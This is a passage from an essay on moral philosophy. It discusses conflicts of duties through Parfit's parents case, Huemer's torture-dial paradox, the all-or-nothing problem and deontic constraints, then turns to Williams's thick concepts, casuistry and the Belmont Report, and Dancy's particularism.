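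The specified rule also replaces one difficulty with another. Before, two rules clearly applied and nothing settled which was stronger. Now we have to decide whether a moderate leak makes a friend's need "urgent", and whether Chris, who has some rice left, can "easily" wait. The problem has changed from indeterminate weights to vague boundaries, which Hurka thought Ross was less able to answer. If Malory replaces "urgent" with a number of litres per hour, others will reasonably ask why that number is the right one.

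Some specifications do avoid weighing. Suppose that Malory and Chris agreed on Saturday morning only because shops are usually open then, and that all Chris wanted was food for the week. Malory can then understand the promise as one to take Chris shopping at some convenient time that weekend, and so can help Sam with the pipes in the morning and take Chris shopping in the afternoon. Malory hasn't judged that the pipes matter more than the food, and the answer would be the same if the food mattered much more, as long as it could wait until the afternoon. The purpose of the promise settled the matter, and Malory can check that purpose by asking Chris.

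Even when Malory has to weigh Chris's claim against Sam's, writing the rule down can be worth the effort. Chris can then object to a particular clause, which is difficult if Malory says only that Sam's claim was stronger. The rule also commits Malory to accepting the same treatment from Chris when the pipes burst in someone else's house.

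## Are there contradictions that weighing duties cannot remove?

The idea of prima facie duties explains how one person can have two conflicting duties without contradiction, since one can outweigh the other. It is less obviously helpful when two people both do their duty and everyone they care about ends up worse off, or when two acts that seem wrong separately seem right together. Philosophers have described several such cases in which people weigh their duties correctly, yet it still seems that several principles most people accept cannot all be true.

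### Two parents who both do their duty

Most people think parents should, within limits, put their own children first. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that this belief can be self-defeating. In his example, each of two parents can either save their own child from a lesser harm or save the other's child from a greater one. Suppose the lesser harm is 3 and the greater is 5, and each child will suffer any harm that neither parent prevents. The table gives the total harm each child suffers.

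| | B protects B's child | B protects A's child |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects A's child** | A's child 5, B's child 5 | A's child 0, B's child 8 |
| **A protects B's child** | A's child 8, B's child 0 | A's child 3, B's child 3 |

Whatever B does, A's child suffers 3 less if A protects it, and B is in the same position. So both parents protect their own children, and each child suffers 5. If each parent had protected the other's child, each child would have suffered 3.

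Weighing the duties more carefully doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose parents may count harm to their own child double. Then A counts the harm of 3 to A's own child as 6, which is more than the harm of 5 to B's child, and correctly protects A's own child. If the greater harm were 7, A would have to protect B's child instead, and the problem would disappear. But as long as parents may give their own children any extra weight, some pair of harms will produce it again.

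Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them will be achieved less well than if none of them had followed it. Here both parents succeed in following the theory, so the bad result doesn't come from failed attempts, as it does with many rules. Utilitarianism avoids the problem in this case because it tells both parents to prevent the larger harm.

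The argument relies on three commonsense premises: parents should give their own children some priority, they should do so whatever other parents do, and it matters whether the children are harmed. Someone could drop the last premise and say that the result is sad but nobody acted wrongly. Parfit replied that this assumes the theory is correct, which is what's in question. He accepted that it might not matter if we failed, through no fault of our own, to keep a trivial promise. But he thought that if our children's suffering didn't matter, morality would be a set of pointless rules for testing our obedience. He also denied that he was assuming consequentialism, because each parent's *own* child ends up worse off, which matters even to someone who ignores the total.

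Parfit therefore revised the premise that parents should give priority to their own children whatever others do. He proposed that when following the ordinary rule would be self-defeating, everybody should ideally do what better achieves each person's aims. Since some people won't cooperate, he added that each person ought to do their part if they believe enough others will. He called the smallest number that would be enough *k*.

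Suppose ten parents can contribute to a project that helps all their children. Each contribution takes 3 units of benefit from the contributor's own child and gives every child 1 unit. If three parents contribute, their children gain 3 units and lose 3, so they are no better off than if nobody had contributed. If four contribute, their children each gain 1 unit overall, so *k*, the smallest number of contributors whose own children benefit, is four. If all ten contribute, every child is 7 units better off. Yet any parent who drops out makes their own child 2 units better off, because the child avoids losing 3 units and misses out on only 1. Love for their own children therefore gives them no reason to contribute, which is why Parfit thought we need to say that they ought to.

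Parfit thought such cases were common. When poor fishermen overfish to feed their children, each one's children eat slightly better than if that fisherman had held back, but the stocks decline and all the children eat worse. Two lawyers who each put their own client first may leave both clients worse off, and governments can do the same to their citizens. The problem also affects duties unrelated to family. Hammerton describes a case from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau's *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (2020). Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless someone treats them. Each has a drug that prevents one killing if they take it themselves and two if they give it to the other. If each takes their own drug to kill fewer people, each kills two, whereas if they swap, each kills one.

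Parfit did not want people to follow his revision regardless of the consequences. He imagined two strangers who can't communicate, each with four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If they love their children, they may find it impossible to let one of their own die, and then together they save two children when they could have saved six. Parfit thought it better on the whole that parents should have such love, even if fewer children are saved as a result, but he saw less excuse for governments that fail to follow the revision.

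Arthur Kuflik defended the ordinary view in *A Defense of Common-Sense Morality* (1986). Hammerton groups him with several critics who argued that Parfit's revision is unnecessary because commonsense morality already has rules or assumptions that prevent self-defeat. Hammerton also notes that Parfit made a significant concession to these critics the same year. Such rules are easy to think of. Parents who can talk to each other can promise to protect each other's children, and the duty to keep promises then applies. Most people would also blame a fisherman who took more than his share while his neighbours held back. The participants who objected to the new fishing hook when many others wanted to use it seem to have reasoned in a similar way.

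If this is right, defenders can keep the priority of one's own children and give up only the claim that it holds regardless of what others do, which few people would have insisted on. It makes little practical difference whether we call Parfit's rule a revision of common sense or a part of it. Parfit's rule and common sense could still differ for strangers who can't make promises to each other, but in that case his practical rule doesn't require a parent to save the other's child either, unless the parent has some reason to expect the same in return.

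Hammerton considers the complaint that such a rule is added only to get rid of the counterexamples. One of his answers is that moral theories often go wrong by considering only the effects of single acts and ignoring what people do together. The fishermen illustrate this, since no single catch does much damage. Parfit's argument therefore bears on ordinary decisions and gives people a reason to make and keep agreements.

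### Two wrongs that help everyone

In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) presented a problem that can arise even when only one person acts. Mary works in a prison where two prisoners, A and B, are being tortured by machines that deliver electric current. She can't stop the torture, but she finds two dials. Turning the first raises A's pain by 1 unit and lowers B's by 2. Turning the second raises B's pain by 1 and lowers A's by 2. Mary turns one and then immediately the other.

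| | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| First dial | 1 unit worse | 2 units better |
| Second dial | 2 units better | 1 unit worse |
| Both dials | 1 unit better | 1 unit better |

Turning the first dial hurts A, who has not agreed to it, in order to help B. Most people think we may not torture one person to spare another somewhat more pain. Even a moderate deontologist would forbid it here, because the benefit is only twice the harm. The same objection applies to the second dial. Yet turning both dials reduces both prisoners' pain and affects nobody else. If a single dial had the same effect, Mary would clearly be right to turn it.

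Huemer's argument has three premises:

1. It is wrong to hurt someone in this way for the sake of a greater but comparable benefit to someone else.
2. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both.
3. It is not wrong to turn both dials.

The words "given that one does the first" are needed because of cases like defusing a bomb by cutting two wires at once. Cutting either wire alone would set off the bomb, but cutting the blue wire is not wrong if one also cuts the red one. Huemer thinks the dials are different because B has a right not to be tortured further whether or not Mary has just turned the other dial.

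Huemer also argues that we can't avoid the problem by counting Mary's behaviour as one act. He compares his argument to Galileo's objection to Aristotle, who thought heavier bodies fall faster. If we tie a musket ball to a cannonball, Aristotle's theory predicts that they will fall faster than the cannonball alone if we count them as one object, and slower if we count them as two. How fast they fall can't depend on how we count them, and Huemer thinks the same is true of whether Mary acts wrongly.

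One reply is that each prisoner might consent to the extra pain on condition that Mary also turns the other dial. Huemer answers that A might refuse any extra pain and agree only to the second dial, which reduces his pain. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, the economist Bryan Caplan compared such a prisoner to someone who foolishly refuses a vaccination while admitting that it would do far more good than the needle does harm. We may not vaccinate that person by force. Huemer replied in the *Knowledge, Reality, and Value Book Club* that nobody needs a victim's permission to turn his torture down. This seems right, but it also suggests a reply to Huemer, since turning both dials might be Mary's way of turning the torture down.

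Huemer had considered the suggestion that Mary harms nobody because nobody's pain increases overall. His counterexample is Jane, a sadist whose torture machine is failing, so her victim's pain is steadily falling. Jane turns up the dial to slow the fall. She plainly harms the victim, even though his pain continues to decrease.

But the two cases differ, because Jane's victim would have been better off if Jane had never touched the dial, while both of Mary's prisoners would have been worse off if Mary had stayed away. A defender could therefore restrict the first premise, so that a harm may be permissible if it is a necessary part of something that leaves everyone affected better off than if the agent had done nothing.

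Huemer regards such a restriction as ad hoc, and he tests it by separating the two acts. Suppose A is in extra pain because someone turned the first dial earlier, and Mary can't remember whether it was her or another guard. It would be strange if she had to find out before she could turn the second dial. Or suppose Mary turns the first dial and quits her job. Ten years later she comes across the same two prisoners in another prison and turns only the second dial. Huemer expects deontologists to condemn both acts, and asks why it should make a difference if the delay is one second instead of ten years.

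A defender can answer the second example by judging Mary's plan as a whole before judging its parts. When she turns the dials one after the other, she carries out a single decision that helps both prisoners. In the ten-year version, she twice decides to hurt one person to help another, with no plan to make it up to the person she hurts. This answer leaves it unclear how long a pause can be before one plan becomes two, but commonsense rules have vague boundaries anyway. The forgotten-dial example is harder to answer, because it implies that whether Mary may now relieve A can depend on what she remembers of her plans.

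*Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* gives a later version of the puzzle in which a defender cannot appeal to a single plan. Two victims each suffer 3 units of pain. One perpetrator can reduce the first victim's pain by 2 while adding 1 to the second's, and another can do the same with the victims swapped, but only if you press a button that enables them both to act. If you press it, both victims end up at 2, so pressing it seems right. Yet each perpetrator would hurt one person to help another, and an act whose only effect is to enable serious wrongs seems wrong.

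A reader of the post objected that utilitarians face the same problem. Suppose two groups boycott a restaurant over its eggs. Either boycott alone would leave the company with less money for animal welfare, but together they would force it to switch to cage-free eggs. This example fails for the same reason as the bomb example, since each boycott does good once the other is under way. A better reply qualifies the rule against enabling wrongdoing. We should not hand a scalpel to a surgeon who means to kill one patient to save five others, because the patient he kills gains nothing, but both torture victims would want you to press the button.

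Huemer thinks consequentialism is the only natural solution to his paradox. But he grants that it seems clearly wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient for his organs, and he has since said that he isn't a utilitarian. Restricting the first premise does less damage to commonsense morality than giving up the judgment that the surgeon acts wrongly.

Mary's dials don't exist in ordinary life, but *The biggest problem with deontology* gives a version with money. One computer program steals $1 from A and gives B $2, and another steals $1 from B and gives A $2, so running both leaves each person $1 richer. Legislators do something similar when they combine a measure that hurts farmers and helps commuters with one that does the opposite. People commonly judge such a bargain as a whole, and the defender wants to judge what Mary does in the same way.

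A case by the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk is harder to dismiss as a matter of counting acts. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* retells it from his paper *People in Suitcases* (2022). A trolley will kill two people on a track unless a bystander pushes a third off a footbridge into its path. The three keep changing places, so that A is on the bridge first, then B, then C, then A again. The bystander can push whoever is on the bridge, or leave, which stops the shuffling. Leaving at the start would also mildly traumatize A. Suppose that we must not kill one person to save two, and that we should never choose an outcome if another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Together, these principles seem to rule out every option.

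| What the bystander does | Who dies | What seems to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until A is back on the bridge | B and C | Pushing C would have saved B |
| Pushes C | C | Leaving would have avoided killing C |
| Leaves while C is on the bridge | A and B | Pushing B would have saved A |
| Pushes B | B | Leaving would have avoided killing B |
| Leaves while B is on the bridge | A and C | Pushing A would have saved C |
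| Pushes A | A | Leaving would have avoided killing A |
| Leaves at the start | B and C | Waiting would have spared A the trauma |

Defenders can avoid the circle by restricting the second principle. They can first exclude the three options that involve pushing someone, and then compare only the rest. Leaving at the start is worse than waiting, so it is wrong too, but the remaining three options are permissible. The bystander is then permitted to wait while B and C die, even though pushing C would have saved B, and C would have died anyway. This is easier to accept given that C would have died anyway only because the bystander chose to wait. It is still a drawback, but it arises only in a very artificial situation.

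### Saving one when you could save two

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) describes a different puzzle, which Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) discusses in detail. Two children are about to die. You can do nothing, save one by sacrificing your arms, or save both by making the same sacrifice.

It seems permissible to save neither child, because losing your arms is so great a sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Suppose you dislike one child and are willing to save the other but not both. Since saving neither is permissible and saving only one is wrong, it seems to follow that you ought to let both die.

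This follows only if we connect the two judgments with the principle that we ought to do a permissible act rather than a wrong one. The principle seems obvious in many cases. For instance, if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing rather than something nasty.

Horton kept the principle and qualified the claim that you may do nothing. On his view, you may refuse if you are unwilling to lose your arms. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you can no longer use the sacrifice as an excuse, so you ought to save both. If you won't save both, you ought at least to save one. But people who make a sacrifice must have been willing to make it, so Horton's view implies that nobody who makes such a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires.

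Pummer also thinks Horton's view may treat generous people unfairly. Two people might both keep their arms and let the children die. One was willing to lose their arms but was too attached to them in the end, while the other never considered it. On Horton's view, only the first acted wrongly, and Pummer doubts that morality requires less of ungenerous people.

Pummer instead rejects the connecting principle. He imagines that you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into red-hot coals, where you die in agony. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. You may press neither, and it seems wrong to press the first when the second is available. But it would be absurd to say that if you won't save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die.

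In Horton's case, on Pummer's view, you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. Saving one is wrong only because it compares badly with saving both. Since it is still better than saving neither, its wrongness is no reason to let both children die. A nasty remark, by contrast, is worse than silence, so its wrongness is a reason to say nothing.

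This means that adding an option can make a permissible act wrong. Saving one child would be heroic if you could save only one. Similarly, offering a guest a broken chair is kind if it is your only chair, but rude if there is a sound one beside it. People can therefore keep both commonsense judgments about the children and give up a principle that most of them have never stated.

The problem also arises in ordinary decisions about charity. Horton and Pummer independently argued that it is often wrong to give money to a charity that saves a few people when another would save many more for the same amount, even if it is permissible to give nothing. Combined with the connecting principle, this would imply that people who won't give to the better charity should keep their money, which would be terrible advice. Pummer's view avoids that implication.

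Someone could also question whether giving to the less effective charity is wrong at all. In Horton's case, the person who saves one child leaves the other to die for no benefit to anybody. But two charities usually help different people, so a gift to the less effective one helps someone whom the other gift would not. Pummer still thinks it wrong to save one child instead of five others when either rescue requires the same sacrifice, but he admits that this judgment is less intuitive than the one about Horton's original case.

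### Why not break a rule once to prevent five breaches?

*The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes a case in which five people are each about to murder an innocent victim, and someone else may be able to prevent all five murders by killing a sixth person. Most people think this killing is forbidden, and philosophers call the rule against it a deontic constraint. *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules* (Hammerton, 2020) defines a constraint as a rule that forbids an act even when it is the only way to prevent others from performing more acts of the same type. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) applies the same reasoning to injuring people and lying to them.

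The paradox is that the constraint seems to undermine its own purpose. We can't explain it by saying that murder is worse than death from disease, as one might in the case of the surgeon, because if Protagonist does nothing, there will be five murders instead of one. A moderate rule doesn't solve the problem either. Even if he may kill one person to prevent a thousand murders, we still have to explain why he may not kill one to prevent five.

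One answer, given in the PhilArchive abstract of a 2023 paper by Bastian Steuwer, is that each person is responsible for not violating rights themselves, even if a violation would prevent somebody else's. This fits Protagonist, since the five murders would be other people's. It works less well for a case by Judith Jarvis Thomson that Huemer retells. A doctor has poisoned five patients and now regrets it, but he can save them only by killing a healthy patient and using that patient's organs. If the doctor refrains, he will have murdered five people instead of one. Most people would still say he must not kill the healthy patient, so wanting to commit as few murders as possible can't be the whole explanation.

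Another answer is that the person who would be killed has a claim not to be used for other people's benefit without his consent, and we respect that claim by leaving him alone. Promises work similarly. Suppose I break my promise to you because I know it will shock five of my friends into keeping theirs. There may be fewer broken promises as a result, but you can fairly complain that I made a promise to you, not a promise to reduce the number of broken promises.

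The five victims also have claims not to be murdered. A defender of the commonsense view will say that these claims are against their murderers, and that although Protagonist ought to help the victims if he can, he may not do so by murdering somebody else. This describes the view accurately, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know why refraining from murder should matter more than preventing several murders.

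Even so, the view isn't contradictory. It holds both that Protagonist must not kill and that all six lives matter equally. These claims contradict each other only if we add that everyone should do whatever leads to the fewest murders, and people who accept the constraint reject that premise. This still leaves Sidgwick's complaint that the ordinary rules lack a deeper explanation.

According to *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, Richard Yetter Chappell has shown that deontologists who are onlookers must hope that Protagonist kills the one person, even though they think it would be wrong. Hammerton notes that some deontologists accept that the outcome would be morally better if he did. People's hopes can conflict with their moral judgments in ordinary life too. A mother may hope that a surgeon will move her child to the front of the queue while agreeing that he shouldn't. But she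 is partial to her child, and it is stranger for an impartial onlooker to hope that someone will commit a murder.

People seldom face this choice in a pure form, because they can rarely be sure that breaking a rule once will prevent five other breaches. When they can be sure, the person they wrong is often the wrongdoer, as when a detective lies to a swindler to stop him cheating pensioners. Most people accept that lie, but they would be less forgiving of a newspaper editor who invented a quotation to bring down a politician who lied every week. A utilitarian could agree about the editor, because the invented quotation would damage trust.

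## Can people act well on moral rules without a theory behind them?

People who condemn the editor's invented quotation can rarely state a general principle explaining why, and few feel they need one. Sidgwick allowed that ordinary rules might guide such people well enough in common circumstances. In *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Skorupski (2001) thinks the obvious reading of this concession is that ordinary morality contains real knowledge. If someone has done me a lot of good out of sheer goodwill, I have reason to be grateful and to show it. I know this is true even though I can't say how much good counts as a lot or how much gratitude is enough.

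A person whose knowledge is this loose still has to decide new cases and needs some way to tell when they have decided badly. Philosophers who defend ordinary morality without a theory have explained how people decide new cases in several quite different ways, but they have had more trouble explaining how people find out that they decided badly.

### Words that describe and judge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams (1985) asked why anyone should expect morality to have a theory. He used "ethical theory" to mean, roughly, a set of general propositions that people could use to test their moral beliefs and replace the ones that failed, much as scientists do with beliefs about nature. He thought the wish for such a theory comes partly from the demand that people give a reason for everything.

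Many people think killing a newborn is much worse than ending an early pregnancy, and they give the difference between an infant and an early fetus as their reason. A philosopher may ask what justifies treating that difference as a reason, and then ask the same about each answer until only very general considerations remain, such as welfare or what everyone could agree to. Williams replied that the questioning has to end somewhere, in a reason that nobody supports with a further one, and he saw no special merit in ending with one such reason rather than several. He also doubted that anybody justifies beliefs by tracing each one back to a more basic one. He borrowed a comparison from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, in which we are like sailors repairing their ship at sea, who can replace some of the planks while standing on the others but can't replace them all at once.

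Williams also thought that the concepts philosophers substituted for everyday ones were often worse. Michael Tooley had proposed that we owe certain duties only to "persons", a category that excludes infants. "Person" sounds like the name of a kind of creature, but it depends on capacities such as self-consciousness and responsibility, which come in degrees. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, and one that suits one purpose won't suit another. Like "promise", the new concept has vague boundaries, and we can tell that it is a bad concept only by comparing it with the ordinary distinctions it was supposed to improve on.

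Williams preferred to start from concepts such as cruelty, cowardice, treachery and gratitude. Philosophers call these "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once, whereas "thin" concepts such as "right" and "ought" describe very little of what happened. Suppose a manager reads out a nervous employee's mistakes at a staff party. Someone who calls this cruel could be wrong, for instance if the employee wrote the list himself as a joke. If the claim is true, it also gives the manager a reason to stop. Loyalty works the same way. We can be wrong about whether someone stood by a friend, and if he did, that usually counts in his favour.

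The philosopher R. M. Hare thought we could split such a concept into a neutral description and an instruction, so that "cruel" would mean "has such-and-such features, and don't do it". Someone with no objection to cruelty could then identify cruel acts by looking for those features. Williams answered that there may be no such set of features. Reading out the list, ignoring a child's greeting, and teasing a hungry dog with food look nothing alike until we see what people have against cruelty. An outsider can learn to use the word correctly without sharing the objection, but only by imagining what it is like to share it.

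This lets Williams explain how people manage without a rule. Those who grow up together learn to see certain cases as alike, and they judge new ones without consulting a formula. He found the same idea in Aristotle. Speakers of a language similarly recognize that a sentence they have never heard is correct, although linguists hope to state the rules behind that ability. Williams thought the comparison with language held only to a limited extent. When two speakers disagree about a sentence, a linguist can record two dialects, but two parents who disagree about whether a punishment is cruel still have to decide whether to use it on their child.

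Bernard Williams thought modern people had too few moral ideas, whereas most theorists suspect that we have too many and that some are prejudices. According to Alan Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024), Williams opposed theories mainly because they speed up the loss of moral ideas by replacing thick concepts, such as disloyalty, with thin ones, such as wrongness. This objection has some merit, because a friend who tells me that I was disloyal tells me much more about what to put right than one who tells me that I acted wrongly.

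But some thick concepts are bad ones. Sidgwick's contemporaries knew how to apply the word "unchaste", and they did a good deal of harm with it. Williams accepted that the stock of such concepts varies between societies, changes over time and is open to criticism. He imagined a society whose members never reflect on their concepts. They can know that a boy's behaviour falls under one of their words, and a visitor can agree that what they say is true, even if he would never use the word himself. Once they start to ask whether it is a good word to have, they may give it up and lose what they knew through it, which is why Williams concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

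Thick concepts therefore explain how people apply the morality they have, but not which parts of it they should keep. They also don't resolve weight indeterminacy, since covering up for a friend can be both loyal and dishonest. The philosopher Colin McGinn adds in *Is Philosophy Ethically Limited?* that people can reject oversimple theories without rejecting theory altogether. He says Kant and Bentham offered idealizations that bring out what matters in rules and in consequences. Williams could accept much of this. He objected to claims that a theory has the authority to overrule the beliefs it started from, and an idealization doesn't have that authority unless someone argues that it does.

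### The point of view of the universe

Williams's main example of a theory that did claim such authority was Sidgwick's. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Williams pointed out that utilitarians also need the intuition that nothing else matters at the most basic level, which many people will reject. Utilitarians sometimes defend it on the ground that a simpler theory is better, but simplicity is an advantage only if the theory still has enough in it to do its job. Williams compared them to the empiricists, whose seemingly modest assumption that the mind is empty at birth forced them into far-fetched accounts of how anyone learns anything.

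His other objection is to the way utilitarians explain honesty and affection. Sidgwick wanted people to go on being truthful, loyal to their friends and especially fond of their own children, because such traits make people happier on the whole. This explanation treats the traits as useful tools, but they are useful only in people who don't see them that way. A man who stays loyal because he has calculated that loyalty is useful is a poor friend, and he will probably stop being loyal when the calculation gives a different result.

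So someone has to know the justification and someone has to have the traits, but Sidgwick was prepared to let these be different people. An enlightened few could live by refined rules with many exceptions, while everyone else kept to the ordinary ones. He accepted that an act might be right if it stayed secret and wrong if it became known, and added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. Williams called the result "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

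Hare put both points of view into one person, who lives by ordinary rules most of the time and examines them as a utilitarian in a "cool hour". Williams thought such a person would have to deliberately forget what he had concluded in the cool hour, or his commitments would give way just when he needed them. Williams also denied that people can step outside their own character to inspect it, because they have to use that character to judge what they find.

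The objection is more convincing against secrecy than against the divided mind. A nurse may know that her hospital tells staff to sit with frightened patients because such patients recover faster, and still sit with this one because he is frightened, without having to forget the hospital's reason. Her position becomes awkward only when the two views conflict, such as when she learns that patients like him do just as well alone. A utilitarian then has to say that she no longer has her reason for staying, and she may disagree.

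Williams cared less about verdicts than readers often suppose. In one of his best-known examples, a traveller named Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain will free nineteen if Jim kills the other himself. As Thomas notes, Williams thought Jim should do it. He objected to how utilitarians reach that answer, because they give no independent weight to the fact that Jim would be the killer.

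The New Zealand philosopher Annette Baier made a different case against moral theory in *Doing Without Moral Theory?* (1985). She observed that Aristotle and Hume assumed their readers broadly agreed in their moral judgments, while later philosophers assumed that people disagreed, and most of them wrote as if they stood above the quarrel. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, in *Why can't a man be more like a woman* (London Review of Books), compared such philosophers to judges who reinterpret old statutes to make them consistent. Baier granted that we need theories about the world in which we act, such as psychology and economics, but doubted that we need another to tell us what to do in it. She admired Hume, who had been in business, worked for a general and served as a diplomat, and who thought that philosophers should learn from other people before advising them.

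This is good advice, but it works best under the conditions that Baier said had disappeared. An experienced adviser can help two people who share most of their moral views and are puzzled by a case. If they disagree about what counts as a good life for a daughter, his experience of business and diplomacy may help him keep the peace, but he won't be able to tell from it which of them is right.

### Starting from clear cases

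Casuistry is an older way of making moral judgments without a theory. Confessors and theologians used it for centuries, until some became so good at finding excuses that the word turned into an insult. Williams thought the insult was deserved. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore casuistry's reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They thought moral understanding rests mainly on typical examples of cruelty, kindness, lying and so on, which even a small child recognizes "at a glance".

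In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), the philosopher Tom Beauchamp describes how casuists decide a case. They begin with paradigm cases, whose verdicts nobody disputes, and compare their main features with those of the case to be decided. They may also draw maxims from past cases, but they treat them as reminders of what mattered there, not as strict rules. Beauchamp compares this to the way judges use precedents.

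In Sidgwick's example, a man promised his dying brother to keep the family shop open, but the customers have all moved away. A casuist would compare this promise with one that clearly still binds and one that clearly doesn't. If the man had promised to hand over some savings to his brother's widow, he would certainly be bound. If he had promised to take his brother fishing in the spring, the death would have ended the obligation. The shop was like the savings, because it was meant to support the widow. Now that it earns nothing, it is more like the fishing trip. So he may close the shop, but he ought to make sure the widow has something to live on. The casuist can reach this conclusion without defining "promise". However, another casuist might be more impressed by the fact that the brother asked for the shop by name, and the method provides no way to decide which resemblance matters more.

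Richard Miller, a scholar of religious ethics, explains that casuists spoke of a doubtful conscience when it was unclear whether a rule applied to a case, and of a perplexed conscience when two duties conflicted and it was unclear which weighed more. Comparing cases is better suited to doubt, because it sorts cases into kinds. To settle a conflict by comparison, a casuist needs a clear case in which the same two duties conflicted and the stakes were similar, and he may not have one.

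Jonsen and Toulmin's best evidence came from their own experience. In 1974, after a series of abuses became public, the US Congress set up a National Commission to protect the human subjects of medical and behavioural research. Jonsen was one of its eleven members and Toulmin worked for it as a consultant. The members included Catholics, Protestants, Jews and atheists, and came from medicine, law, psychology and philosophy. According to Jonsen and Toulmin, they usually agreed when they discussed particular kinds of research, such as experiments on children or prisoners. But they reported that the members gave different reasons for their votes and could not agree on "why they agreed about it".

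But the members of the Commission that wrote the Belmont Report agreed on something more general than cases. Beauchamp points out that Congress had told the Commission to look into the basic ethical principles of research, and that its members struggled with this from 1974 to 1978. They settled on three principles: respect for persons, which is the basis for informed consent; beneficence, for weighing risks against benefits; and justice, for choosing subjects fairly. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say that the report developed the general principles on which the Commission's recommendations rested.

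The dates give some support to each side. The Commission published its first recommendations, on research involving fetuses, in 1975, so it can't have deduced them from a report it finished in 1978. But the members discussed principles throughout, and may well have had them in mind when they talked about prisoners and children. Jonsen, Toulmin and Beauchamp aren't neutral witnesses, because all three worked on the Belmont Report and each later championed the method he thought had produced it. Probably the members agreed about the cases and about a few broad principles, but disagreed about what justified those principles. A Catholic and an atheist can both believe in informed consent without agreeing on why people deserve respect. If so, the Commission relied on principles but did without a theory behind them.

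Agreement within a committee also doesn't prove that the committee was right. The medical ethicist John Arras raises this kind of worry about consensus in *Getting Down to Cases*, and he also asks how casuists decide which cases are morally significant. Beauchamp complained that casuists had "overstated the promise and output power" of their method, because the facts of a case don't settle anything until we bring our values to them. Hanson, a philosopher at Indiana University, replied that this complaint assumes a sharp division between facts and values. Williams would have agreed with Hanson, since a person who sees that the manager was cruel doesn't first note neutral facts and then add a value.

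Hanson's answer is fair, but the difficulty remains. For forty years, US government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease would progress. The doctors described this as observing nature. A casuist who accepts that description will reason correctly but from the wrong paradigm, comparing the study to watching the weather when it was more like withholding food from a prisoner.

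### Reasons that change sides

Casuists still allow maxims, and Ross's duties always count in the same direction, even when something outweighs them. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral thought needs either maxims or duties of this kind. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends particularism, the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on general principles. His main argument is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it.

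If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But suppose I find out that you stole it from the library. Dancy thinks I then have no reason at all to return it to you, not just a weaker reason than I have to take it to the library. Pleasure can even become a reason against something. Everyone's enjoyment usually counts in favour of an outing, but if the outing is to a public execution, the crowd's enjoyment makes it worse.

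Dancy also distinguishes reasons from the conditions under which they are reasons. If I promised to help you, my promise is a reason to help. It counts only if nobody forced me to make it, but the absence of force is not a further reason to help. A sensible person notices how such facts fit together in a particular case. This view helps explain why Sidgwick's rule about promises kept acquiring conditions. Each one described a circumstance in which a promise stops counting, and Dancy sees no reason why the list should ever be complete.

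In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons can behave as Dancy says, but deny that this makes principles impossible, because we can put the condition into the principle. "Return what you borrow to the lender, unless the lender had no right to it" deals with the stolen book, and "pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" deals with the execution. They also argue that people often know what they ought to do. To know that I should return a book, I have to be able to tell that nothing has cancelled my reason to return it. If the things that might cancel it were endless and had no pattern, I could never tell. So they must be few enough for an ordinary person to learn, and people can at least try to write down what they can learn.

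They are clearly right that Dancy's examples don't rule out principles. Their argument from knowledge is less decisive, because people learn many things they can't write down, such as how to recognize a friend's walk. The history of promises doesn't settle the matter either. Sidgwick never arrived at an agreed rule, as Dancy would expect, but he listed only seven conditions, and a person who knows them will seldom meet a case that needs an eighth. Dancy himself allows that a few features, such as causing pointless pain to an unwilling victim, may always count the same way. Particularists may therefore need fewer principles than Ross, but they haven't shown that they need none.

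In *Moral Particularism* (2000), Hooker objects that particularists are harder to trust. Suppose a stranger offers to repair my roof in the autumn if I pay her now, and all I know about her is that she is a committed particularist. She doesn't believe that having promised is always a reason to do what one promised, so in October she will look at the whole situation and decide whether to do the repair. I would be wiser to deal with someone who thinks a promise always counts for a lot, even if that person will also break one in an emergency. Hooker thinks a society of particularists would lose much of the benefit of relying on one another.

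Dancy replies that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. If the roofer judges well, she will see in October that I paid her and that my roof leaks, and I can predict now that she will. This is a good answer when people know each other's judgment, as old friends do. But I don't know the roofer's judgment, so it would help me to know in advance that she accepts a simple rule. She could promise to behave as if promises always counted, but I would have to wonder whether that promise would count for her in October. The objection doesn't show that particularism is false, since it could be true even if it would be bad for people who make promises to believe it.

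Bernard Williams had some sympathy with particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* says that he sometimes accepted the label "particularist", but it criticizes particularists for showing remarkably little interest in particular moral issues. Casuists have dealt with such issues, at least by serving on committees.

### Gert's ten rules

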